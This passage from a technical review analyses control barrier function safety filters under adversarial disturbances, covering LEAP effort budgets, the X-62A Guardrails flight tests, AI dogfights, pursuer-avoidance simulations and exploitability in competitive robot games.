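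Raising the gain k reduces the lag but amplifies sensor noise. With k = 10 per second, a sudden error of 1 m/s in the measured closing speed shifts the estimate by 10 m/s². Fikri's guarantee excludes measurement noise and the effects of sampling, and the part of the error that comes from model uncertainty remains at any gain. In *Unified Disturbance Aware Safe Kinematic Control for Closed-Architecture Robots* (2025), the bound on the estimation error is proportional to the sampling time, which was one millisecond in the experiment.

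The observer also needs time to converge. The proof in *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2026) covers a robot arm's joint limits only after the estimation error has fallen within its assumed bound. Fikri's version also covers the period before convergence, because η includes the initial error, but the filter is more restrictive until that error decays.

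Dong and colleagues use an observer whose error decays to zero even while the disturbance changes. The proof of convergence requires known bounds on the disturbance and on its first and second derivatives. With a decay constant of 10 per second, an initial error bound of 25 m/s² falls below 0.2 m/s² within a second. After that, the filter keeps almost no margin, so it has little protection against a sudden manoeuvre that exceeds those bounds.

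None of these papers tests an opponent who knows about the observer, but the closing-vehicle equations show what such an opponent could do. If the opponent coasts until the vehicle reaches the boundary at 200 m/s, then abruptly accelerates toward it at 25 m/s², the filter brakes too gently for the next fifth of a second, and the vehicle ends up about 12 metres inside the minimum separation. The violation is larger if the opponent first accelerates away at 25 m/s², because the filter relies on that acceleration and requires only 2.5 m/s² of braking at the boundary. An instant reversal then puts the vehicle about 29 metres inside.

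A real aircraft has to roll before it can reverse its turn, so the designer can base ω on its maximum roll rate. If the designer knows the type of aircraft, the opponent cannot hide this limit by flying gently.

### Bounds learned from data

When a bound cannot be derived from physics, engineers can estimate one from recorded disturbances. Emam and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the disturbance at each state and the uncertainty of that prediction. They use these predictions to construct the convex hulls described earlier. The bound can then be tighter in states the robot has visited often than in others.

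Conformal prediction can also set a bound without assuming a particular probability distribution. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 flights and notes the largest disturbance in each. The 991st smallest of these values bounds the disturbance throughout a new flight with a probability of at least 99%. This holds if the new flight is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information.

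Seo and Bajcsy calibrate their disturbance set in this way, using whole trajectories because consecutive moments in one trajectory are not exchangeable. They tested their filter on a simulated car that observes itself through images, calibrating on 1,000 trajectories with a 1% error rate. When the car's steering could reverse at any moment, their filter had a failure rate of 3.8%, compared with 11.4% for a filter that ignored disturbances. The rates were 2.1% and 21.8% when a disturbance shifted the car's position instead.

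The same technique can cover errors in the estimated state. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) converts a conformal bound on the estimation error into a bound on the sensor mismatch, then multiplies that by the estimator's sensitivity to get a disturbance bound for a game-based barrier. The sensitivity has to come from analysis or a cautious estimate based on earlier data.

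Exchangeability is plausible for gusts on a route the aircraft flies daily, but the 99% figure would not hold against an opponent who deliberately flies in new ways.

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2023) shows in simulation how an opponent can exploit a system that narrows its bound as it learns. In the main example, a car meets someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian or a much faster Segway rider. The car updates its belief about which one it is facing and stops guarding against a type whose probability falls below 20%. An opponent may therefore move ambiguously at first and exploit the car's mistake later.

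Their solution adds the car's belief to the state in the Isaacs equation. The worst-case opponent then chooses each movement for its effect on both the positions and the belief, and the car can act early to make the opponent reveal its type. They compared this policy with three others in 1,000 trials. The last column shows the results when the opponent broke the assumption by acting like a type that the car gave a probability as low as 5%.

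| Policy | Failures, assumption holds | Average time | Failures, assumption broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the most likely type | 11% | 4.5 s | 16.4% |
| Ignore unlikely types | 3.1% | 5.2 s | 3.7% |
| Include the belief in the game | 0% | 4.7 s | 3.3% |
| Always guard against both types | 0% | 6.3 s | 0% |

Planning for deception avoided most of the delay caused by full robustness. But when the opponent violated the assumption, only the policy that never narrowed its bound had no failures. A hostile pilot would look for this weakness, though the designer of a road vehicle might reasonably accept it.

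### Limiting the total effort

A bound at each instant allowed the earlier opponent with d̄ = 45 m/s² to gain an impossible 1,800 m/s. A cumulative limit rules this out by capping the total:

A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ ℓ(d(s)) ds < D for all t.

Here ℓ is the effort rate, which is zero when there is no disturbance, and D is the budget. If ℓ(d) = |d|, then A is the total change in speed that the opponent has produced, in m/s. If ℓ is quadratic in d, A measures the disturbance's energy.

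Limiting both the size of the disturbance at each instant and its total over time can recover much of the safe set. Suppose the opponent can accelerate at up to 45 m/s² but can add no more than 200 m/s of closing speed in total. A vehicle closing at 200 m/s then needs about 1,160 metres to stop, compared with 4,000 metres under the acceleration limit alone.

Researchers had already used cumulative limits to compute reachable sets and to design barrier functions. So, Yu and Fan (2026), in *LEAP-CBF*, use one to measure how safe a state is. Their least-effort adversarial potential, or LEAP, is the smallest total effort that a disturbance needs to make the vehicle fail while it follows a fixed backup controller:

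J(x) = inf over d of ∫₀ᵀ ℓ(d(t)) dt

where T is the time at which the vehicle, starting from x, enters the failure set. J is zero in the failure set and infinite if no disturbance can cause a failure.

For the closing vehicle, let the backup controller accelerate away at the full 50 m/s² and let the effort be |d|. The opponent's cheapest attack is a single sudden push at the start, because speed gained early covers the most distance. A push of J m/s raises the stopping distance to (v + J)²/100. Setting this equal to the available distance gives

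J = 10√(r − r_min) − v

as long as the right side is positive.

This measure can rank states differently from the safety margin in metres. A vehicle closing at 200 m/s from 500 metres beyond the minimum would stop with 100 metres to spare if the opponent coasted. A vehicle 100 metres beyond the minimum with no closing speed has the same margin. However, an opponent could make the first vehicle fail with a push of 24 m/s, but would need a push of 100 m/s to make the second fail.

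### Three filters for an effort budget

The simplest LEAP filter passes the desired command while J > D and otherwise switches to the backup controller. By definition, a failure from a state where J = D requires a total disturbance of at least D, so a smaller total cannot cause one. However, the set where J ≥ D is not forward invariant, because a disturbance can still reduce J below D.

So and colleagues found that this filter chatters near J = D. Their second filter smooths the commands by using J − D as an ordinary CBF and leaving the disturbance out of the CBF condition. This works because the backup controller never lowers J when there is no disturbance. The filter solves the quadratic program while J > D, and switches to the backup controller when J ≤ D or the program has no solution.

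The table compares this filter, using a budget of 50 m/s and α(J − D) = 0.5(J − D), with the robust filter for an opponent who can accelerate at 25 m/s². The vehicle is closing at 200 m/s. The last two columns give the least braking each filter allows.

| Distance beyond r_min | Effort needed, J | LEAP filter | Robust filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 m | 50 m/s | 50 m/s² (backup) | outside the safe set |
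| 700 m | 65 m/s | 30.5 m/s² | outside the safe set |
| 800 m | 83 m/s | 18.9 m/s² | 50 m/s² |
| 1,000 m | 116 m/s | −1.5 m/s² | 37.5 m/s² |

The budget allows a disturbance of 25 m/s² for two seconds, but it also allows one of 100 m/s², twice what the brakes can counter, for half a second. A robust CBF designed for a bound of 100 m/s² has no safe states.

The third filter keeps a reserve only for the effort that the opponent has left. It measures the effort A spent so far and requires

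min over d of [J̇ + ℓ(d)] ≥ −κ(J − D + A)

where κ is a positive constant. This keeps J ≥ D − A as long as A < D. If the effort is quadratic, the disturbance is unbounded and both it and the command enter the equations of motion linearly, this is still a quadratic program. The filter has to track the disturbance, which in practice would require something like an observer.

Because J has no formula for most vehicles, So and colleagues learn it. They train an adversary to find the least disturbance that makes the current backup controller fail, then train the backup controller to keep that amount high. They repeat the adversary's training against the final backup controller and use two classifiers to mark states where J is zero or should be very large. The safety theorems apply to the exact J, not to this approximation, and So and colleagues have no proof that the training converges. If the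 adversary misses an attack that needs less disturbance, the learned J is too high and the filter may intervene too late.

### How LEAP performed

So and colleagues tested the second filter, which does not need to track the effort spent. They compared LEAP mainly with a learned barrier based on the Isaacs equation, which guards against disturbances up to a fixed bound at each instant. They also compared it with a learned barrier that ignores disturbances and with two hand-designed barriers, one of them robust. In simulation, they ran each filter setting with 200 random seeds.

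The first demonstration applied disturbances with short, large peaks to a double integrator. LEAP kept the system safe in the runs shown, while the game-based filter allowed collisions under both of the disturbance bounds shown. The peaks exceeded those bounds, so the collisions do not contradict the game-based filter's guarantee, but the total disturbance stayed within LEAP's budget. With larger bounds, the game-based filter became as safe as LEAP but intervened more.

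In the Dubins-car test, a car moving at constant speed had to steer to a goal around a circular obstacle while random noise disturbed its steering. Among settings that were safe in at least 95% of runs, LEAP reached the goal fastest as the noise increased. It let the car pass close to the obstacle when the car's heading made a collision hard for the noise to cause. But the noise never stops, so its total effort would exceed any fixed budget in a long enough run, and LEAP's result here is therefore empirical rather than backed by its theorem.

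The crowd test came closest to modelling an opponent. A robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross 12 metres through five agents that normally moved at 0.9 m/s. When an agent came within sensing range, an adversary could briefly push it towards the robot. The game-based filter gave too little protection with small bounds and stopped the robot from making progress with large ones. LEAP achieved a better combination of safety and completed crossings than the filter did with any bound tested, although LEAP's training placed no limit on the size of a disturbance. LEAP is designed for disturbances like these brief pushes, so a test with sustained pursuit might have given a different result.

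In a third simulation, six agents had to swap positions while their accelerations lagged behind their commands. None of the filters had been trained with this latency. The game-based filter was competitive at moderate latency but deteriorated sharply as latency grew, while LEAP remained the most robust.

The hardware test used a four-legged Unitree Go2, which had 30 seconds to walk through four waypoints while avoiding a small drone. During training the drone flew straight at constant speed, but in the test it randomly turned towards the robot. LEAP had the best safety rate and got closest to the final waypoint, followed by the game-based filter. The drone's turns were not based on knowledge of the filter or chosen to defeat it, so the test measured robustness to unexpected motion more than to a deliberate attack.

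### When an opponent has a budget

An effort budget is easiest to justify when the disturbance depends on a physical resource that runs out. A spacecraft's propellant limits the total change in velocity its thrusters can produce, which is exactly the integral of |d|. An interceptor whose motor has burned out can maneuver only by using up its remaining speed and height. Wind has no such limit, and even a steady breeze would eventually exceed any budget.

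A fighter aircraft is a less convincing case. Most of its turning acceleration comes from lift, so fuel does not directly limit it, and the engine can restore some of the speed lost in a hard turn. Its fuel may also last too long for a budget to help. An opponent that could accelerate towards the closing vehicle at 25 m/s² for a minute would have a budget of 1,500 m/s, which requires almost 29 kilometres of room at a closing speed of 200 m/s.

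An opponent's top speed limits how much closing speed it can add in one acceleration, but it does not bound A, because the opponent can slow down and accelerate again, adding to A each time. The switching filter can cope with this if the vehicle recovers between attacks because, according to the proof, a disturbance must use up all of D after the last moment at which J equalled D, so earlier effort does not count.

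So and colleagues do not test an opponent who exceeds the budget. In the closing-vehicle example, suppose the vehicle is 625 metres beyond the minimum separation and closing at 200 m/s, which leaves just enough room to brake if the disturbance stays within a budget of 50 m/s. An opponent accelerating steadily at 25 m/s² exceeds that budget after two seconds. Despite full braking, the vehicle crosses the minimum separation 4.3 seconds after the attack begins, still closing at 94 m/s.

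The filter that tracks the effort used is easier to exploit if the budget is only an assumption. An opponent could accelerate towards the vehicle for one second and away for the next, both at 25 m/s². The closing speed would be unchanged, but the opponent would appear to have used its whole 50 m/s budget. The filter would then require no reserve and might let the vehicle approach to 400 metres at 200 m/s. If the opponent then accelerated towards the vehicle at 25 m/s² again, the vehicle would cross the minimum separation 2.3 seconds later at 141 m/s, even with full braking.

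## Flight tests and simulated air combat

Engineers have flown a barrier-based safety filter on a fighter aircraft, though without an opponent. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (March 2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues describe Guardrails, a filter they installed on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified for testing autonomous flight software. Working with the US Air Force Test Pilot School, they completed 14 test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. To their knowledge, nobody had used a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft before.

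### Guardrails on the X-62A

Guardrails is a blended filter. In each cycle it simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees in whichever direction is shorter. The smallest safety margin along that turn is h, and inside the safe set the backup command gets the weight

λ = e^(−βh)

while the pilot's command gets 1 − λ. A larger β makes the filter intervene later. Like other blended filters, Guardrails needs no gradient, which would be expensive to compute for a model with eight state variables.

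| Limit | Setting | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor | 0.2 to 4 g | clipping the command | overshoots of a fraction of a g |
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | blending | no violation, but some oscillation and early activation |
| Geofence | vertical boundary | blending | no violation |

A human pilot flew the tests and tried to break the limits. In the altitude test, the pilot climbed to the ceiling and kept pushing against it, then descended to the floor and did the same. The pilot kept partial control throughout, and λ fell quickly once the aircraft turned away from a limit. In the geofence test, the filter banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the boundary. The pilot then commanded aggressive rolls towards the fence for about 25 seconds, but they had little effect because λ was close to 1.

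Later tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot banked 75 degrees towards the fence and lowered the nose, so that the aircraft reached the fence and the floor at the same time. The filter turned it away from the fence. When the pilot pulled hard to avoid the floor, the filter allowed the climb but capped the command at 4 g. In another test, the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed the limits for ten minutes.

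Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, even though the measured load factor sometimes exceeded its limits. In the filter's model, the load factor approaches the commanded value without overshooting, so clipping the command is enough to keep it within limits. The real aircraft's response is more complicated, and the filter had no margin for this error. The researchers suggest adding a margin or using a better model of the actuators.

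The oscillation came from blending the pilot's command with the backup controller's. If the pilot keeps commanding 0.2 g to push the nose down while the backup controller commands 1.5 g, the blend equals 1 g, enough for level flight, when λ is about 0.62. If the aircraft sinks, λ rises and the backup command lifts it. As it climbs, λ falls and the pilot's command pushes it down again. The researchers could have reduced the oscillation by cutting the pilot's authority more sharply or choosing a more forceful backup manoeuvre, but they wanted the pilot to keep adequate control near the limits. The filter also became active relatively far from the altitude floor, and they propose tuning the manoeuvre and the blending function to make it less conservative.

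### Why the pilot was an easier adversary

The pilot's inputs were adversarial, but they passed through the filter before reaching the aircraft. Guardrails multiplies the pilot's command by 1 − λ, which is zero at the boundary, so even a violent command has no effect there. The filter cannot scale down an enemy's turn, which is a disturbance it can counter only with the controls of the aircraft it protects.

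The model also neglected wind, which could affect geofencing. At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, a level 90-degree turn takes about 18 seconds. A 20 m/s wind towards the fence would carry the aircraft about 370 metres in that time. Banking at 75 degrees would shorten the turn and cut the drift to about 170 metres, but the aircraft would need almost 4 g to hold altitude.

Singletary and colleagues left avoidance of other aircraft to future work, so their flights don't test robustness to an opponent's manoeuvres. They suggest including the distance between the two aircraft in the safety function and using an evasive manoeuvre as the backup. The filter would have to predict the other aircraft's motion during that manoeuvre, and a robust version would need a disturbance bound for that motion.

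There were only 14 test points. Even if they had been identical, independent trials, success in all 14 would rule out only failure rates above about 19% at 95% confidence.

### The AI dogfights

The US defence research agency DARPA announced in 2024 that AI agents had flown the X-62A in dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. The aircraft relied on safety trips, which disconnect the experimental controller when the aircraft exceeds a limit, and on safety pilots who could take over at any time. According to the US Air Force, the pilots did not have to use their safety switch during the dogfights.

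A safety trip that hands control to a person works like a switching filter with a human backup controller. It can enforce a fixed limit, but avoiding an opponent after the handover depends on the pilot's judgement. The opposing F-16 pilot also wanted to avoid a collision, so the flights provide little evidence about an opponent willing to collide.

The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 610 metres) at a reported 1,200 miles per hour, presumably their closing speed. In the earlier sidestepping calculation, which used the same speed, an aircraft had to start its sidestep at least 1,310 metres away to miss by 150 metres if the opponent held its course, and 1,860 metres away if the opponent could accelerate sideways at 25 m/s². At 610 metres on an exact collision course, 1.1 seconds remain, and sidestepping at 50 m/s² would move the aircraft 32 metres in that time.

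A robust filter might still have allowed the pass. The calculated distances apply to a collision course, and the reported figures do not include the distance between the aircraft's paths or the direction each was turning. If the aircraft were already due to pass 600 metres apart, with no sideways closing speed, the filtered aircraft could keep that gap by matching the opponent's turn, and the filter would not have to intervene earlier.

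A conflict is more likely when the aircraft attacks, because an attacker lining up a head-on gun shot may fly close to a collision course. A filter that needs 1,860 metres to preserve the miss distance would have to break off the attack at about three times the reported separation.

### Collision avoidance in simulation

After simulations with a simple aircraft model, Molnar and his colleagues also tested their filter on a detailed model of the X-62A derived from flight data. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew the aircraft, which was initially heading towards another aircraft. The filter changed the network's acceleration, roll and pitch commands, and the aircraft avoided the collision.

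The simulation also monitored limits that the filter's model did not include, such as those on angle of attack and control-surface deflection, and would stop if the aircraft exceeded any of them. Molnar and colleagues tuned the filter until the aircraft stayed within these limits. The run shows that a barrier designed on a simple model can work on a more realistic one. As in the earlier simulations, however, the filter did not formally enforce actuator limits.

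They used the simpler model to compare this design with one that only chooses a safe velocity and leaves the existing flight controller to track it. The second design includes an ISSf term to account for tracking error. It avoids the need to derive a barrier for the aircraft's full equations of motion, but it required larger control inputs in the same encounter.

### A barrier measured in time

In *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026) simulated pursuers that try to ram the protected aircraft. Their barrier uses the adversarial time-to-collision τ, which is the shortest time in which a pursuer could hit the protected aircraft if the pursuer manoeuvred as hard as it could and the protected aircraft kept its current velocity. The barrier is h = τ − τ_c, where τ_c is the minimum time the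 designer accepts.

Suppose two vehicles are 1,000 metres beyond their minimum separation and closing at 200 m/s. If neither accelerates, they reach the minimum in 5 seconds. If the opponent can accelerate at 25 m/s², they could reach it in 4 seconds. The difference is greater in three dimensions, where two aircraft flying straight will usually miss each other, making the ordinary time-to-collision infinite. The adversarial time-to-collision, which accounts for the opponent's possible acceleration, is finite if the pursuer can fly faster than the protected aircraft is flying and can accelerate in any direction.

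Because τ depends on velocity, the barrier has relative degree one, but a single threshold doesn't suit every speed. At the edge of the closing vehicle's robust safe set, τ is 3.3 seconds at 200 m/s but only 1.7 seconds at 100 m/s. A 3.3-second threshold would require the vehicle to stay about 470 metres outside the minimum separation at 100 m/s, although 200 metres is enough. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues leave the relationship between τ_c and control authority to future work.

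The safety theorem covers every admissible pursuer if the barrier is exact and the program always has a solution. Computing the exact time is too slow, so the calculation uses an assumed steering law for the pursuer, which limits the guarantee to pursuers that follow that law. A neural network then approximates the result. For times below 30 seconds, its average error was less than 1.5 seconds, but even the narrower guarantee fails if the network sometimes overestimates the time. Training it never to overestimate would restore that guarantee but make the filter more conservative.

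In the main simulation, eight aircraft flew between waypoints on a sphere with a radius of 3.75 kilometres. They cruised at 250 m/s and could reach 500 m/s, while three pursuers had a top speed of either 450 or 750 m/s. Each run lasted 50,000 simulated seconds, and coming within 200 metres counted as a collision. The researchers compared their filter with a distance barrier extended to include speed, and tuned each to reduce collisions and reach more waypoints.

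| Pursuers | Filter | Collisions per 100 s | Waypoints per aircraft per 100 s | Waypoints per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.170 | 2.19 | 103 |
| None | Distance barrier | 0.034 | 0.68 | 159 |
| None | Time barrier | 0.012 | 1.99 | 1,327 |
| Slower | None | 5.10 | 2.19 | 3.4 |
| Slower | Distance barrier | 0.240 | 1.31 | 44 |
| Slower | Time barrier | 0.100 | 2.41 | 193 |
| Faster | None | 6.69 | 2.19 | 2.6 |
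| Faster | Distance barrier | 5.08 | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| Faster | Time barrier | 2.54 | 1.27 | 4.0 |

The last column is calculated from the other two, treating the collision rate as the total for all eight aircraft. Against slower pursuers, the time barrier reduced collisions by 98% compared with using no filter. The aircraft also reached more waypoints because they sped up to escape.

Faster pursuers were much harder to avoid. Even with the time barrier, a collision occurred about every 39 seconds. The distance barrier was too conservative when judged by waypoints reached per collision. It reduced collisions by only 24% and waypoints reached by 70%, so aircraft using it did worse on this measure than aircraft with no filter.

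The time barrier's advantage depended on the mission. In formation flight against faster pursuers, aircraft using it had only 9% fewer collisions than those using the distance barrier, although they reached over 50% more waypoints. They also stayed closer to their assigned positions, with an average error of 8.8 kilometres compared with 16.4. In formation flight against slower pursuers, the distance barrier prevented every collision, while the time barrier allowed 0.028 per 100 seconds.

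These figures are hard to transfer to a real fighter. The simulated aircraft could turn at 0.4 radians per second, which at 500 m/s is an acceleration of about 20 g. They also kept flying after a collision, so those without the filter could keep collecting waypoints when a real aircraft would have been lost. The pursuers used a fixed steering rule and did not learn to exploit the filter.

### Whether a filter makes a policy easier to beat

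An opponent who knows how a filter responds may be able to exploit it. For example, feinting towards the filtered aircraft could make it turn away and give up a good position. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with four-legged robots in *Turning Safety into Competence*. They measured exploitability, the gap between a policy's worst result against any opponent and the result that optimal play would guarantee.

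The earlier theorem on training with a perfect filter extends to two players. Suppose both players train with perfect filters and reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither can gain by changing only its own. Then no opponent who also acts safely can exploit either player. As in the single-player case, the filter removes no safe strategy, so any safe strategy that could exploit a player was already available during training.

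An enemy pilot willing to risk a collision could fly straight at an aircraft with a safety filter and make it give way. Wu and colleagues discourage this in their game with a rule that if two robots collide, the one closing faster loses, but air combat has no such rule.

In their experiment, two simulated robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field each tried to reach the opponent's line first. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers learned a Q-CBF filter and kept it on while they trained the playing policy. They compared the result with four methods that train one policy both to win and to stay safe, and tested each method with and without the same filter added afterwards.

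The strongest opponent tested had a net win rate (wins minus losses, as a share of games) of 0.11 against the policy trained with the filter, and between 0.54 and 0.75 against the other policies. Some opponents had no filter, so the result is not limited to opponents who play safely. However, the test used existing policies as opponents and did not train a new one to beat each finished policy. Such an opponent might do better, so 0.11 may understate how exploitable the policy trained with the filter is.

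The researchers also tested an asymmetric game in which one robot attacks a target line and the other defends it. This table gives the percentages of games won and of games without a safety violation. In every row except the first, the last two columns refer to the filter added after training.

| Training method | Wins, no filter | Safe games, no filter | Wins, with filter | Safe games, with filter |
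|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the filter | – | – | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| End the episode on a violation | 68.1% | 69.7% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalise violations | 51.4% | 68.9% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 63.0% | 67.6% | 49.5% | 75.7% |
| Limit the expected violations | 22.3% | 46.9% | 30.6% | 71.4% |

Adding a filter after training lowered the win rate of the policy in the second row by 22 percentage points and made it no safer. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the repeated overrides described earlier, which occur when a policy has been trained without the filter. In the symmetric game, however, the filter made all four policies safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points.

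Training with the filter avoided much of this drawback, but the resulting policy still had a safety violation in 10% of the symmetric games. Against a human opponent, the real robot succeeded in seven of ten attacking trials and seven of ten defending trials. These results are encouraging, but they come from a small robot that can stop, unlike a fighter aircraft.

### Limits that apply in any fight

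Avoiding an armed opponent is harder than avoiding the ground because the opponent can manoeuvre. In *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, Squires, Odom and Kira (2025) trained a simulated 7-kilogram drone to fly past waypoints, with no opponent, while a barrier enforced limits on its speed, pitch and altitude.

The drone never broke a limit during training with the barrier, whereas every comparison method had at least 10,000 episodes with a violation. Its reward was comparable to, though slightly below, the best unconstrained method's, which Squires and colleagues attribute to waypoints they deliberately placed out of reach. With a pitch limit of 10 degrees, the drone can climb only about 17 metres between waypoints 100 metres apart, but the next waypoint could be 25 metres higher.

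The drone's motion is not convex in its controls, so finding the smallest safe correction would take too long. The researchers tested approximations instead. Even a crude override, which replaced each unsafe command with a fixed recovery action however far that action was from the desired command, performed competitively.

Their barrier predicts how much height the drone will lose before it can level out. At 20 m/s and 10 degrees nose-down, it requires only about 1.2 metres above the floor. A fighter pulling out of a 30-degree dive at 200 m/s with a net acceleration of 3 g needs about 180 metres, still much less than the kilometres in some of the opponent-avoidance calculations. Wind and model error add to this height, but the opponent's manoeuvres do not, because the ground is fixed. The opponent may still exploit the filter by forcing the aircraft low, where its next move is predictable.

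Some of the limits in the X-62A tests would be harder to justify in combat. Every aircraft has a structural limit, but the 4 g limit in the tests was far below what an F-16 can withstand. At 200 m/s, a level turn has a radius of about 1,050 metres at 4 g, compared with about 460 metres at 9 g. Survival may also matter more than a geofence if the aircraft must cross it to escape a missile. The designer has to decide which limits the aircraft may break in an emergency.

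A filter can also slow an aircraft while keeping it within every limit, and in combat the aircraft may then have too little speed to avoid the next attack. Singletary and colleagues report rapid losses of speed in some tests, and their filter's model did not predict airspeed. They suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent these losses.

### When a filter is too conservative for combat

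Whether a filter is too conservative depends on how much it reduces the controller's combat performance. Four measures can test this. Each should compare the same controller with and without the filter against the same opponents.

| Measure | What to record | Why it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention range | Distance and closing speed when the filter first changes a command | An early change may be too small to matter |
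| Time overridden | Share of the fight with an intervention, and the size of the changes | A short intervention can ruin the only chance to fire |
| Objectives lost | Shots, interceptions or waypoints missed | A reckless aircraft may achieve more before it crashes |
| Survival | Losses to collisions, terrain and enemy fire together | The result depends on how good the opponents are |

Measures of survival should count losses to enemy fire as well as collisions, because a filter can prevent collisions and still make the aircraft easier to shoot down. Suppose an aircraft without a filter has a 2% chance of being lost in a collision and a 10% chance of being shot down. A filter with a large disturbance bound cuts the collision risk to 0.5%, but its early turns raise the risk of being shot down to 13%. The total risk rises from 12% to 13.5%, so this filter is too conservative. A smaller bound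 that gave risks of 1% and 10.5% would lower the total to 11.5%, even though it allowed more collisions than the larger bound.

A commander may accept a higher risk of losing an uncrewed aircraft to complete the mission. A filter that is acceptable on a patrol could therefore be too conservative for an interception.

None of the aircraft tests described here establishes the largest acceptable disturbance bound. Guardrails did not use a bound for an opponent, and the detailed X-62A simulation did not measure combat losses. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues changed the pursuers' speed, which shows how a stronger opponent affects the results. Finding the acceptable bound would require keeping the opponent fixed, varying the filter's bound and measuring the effect on survival and the mission.

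One bound may not suit every threat. Many air-to-air missiles can turn much harder than a fighter, so if the bound covers a missile's full acceleration, no starting distance is safe in the sidestepping model. A useful filter would also have to account for the missile's limited range and energy, because the aircraft may be able to survive until the missile can no longer reach it.
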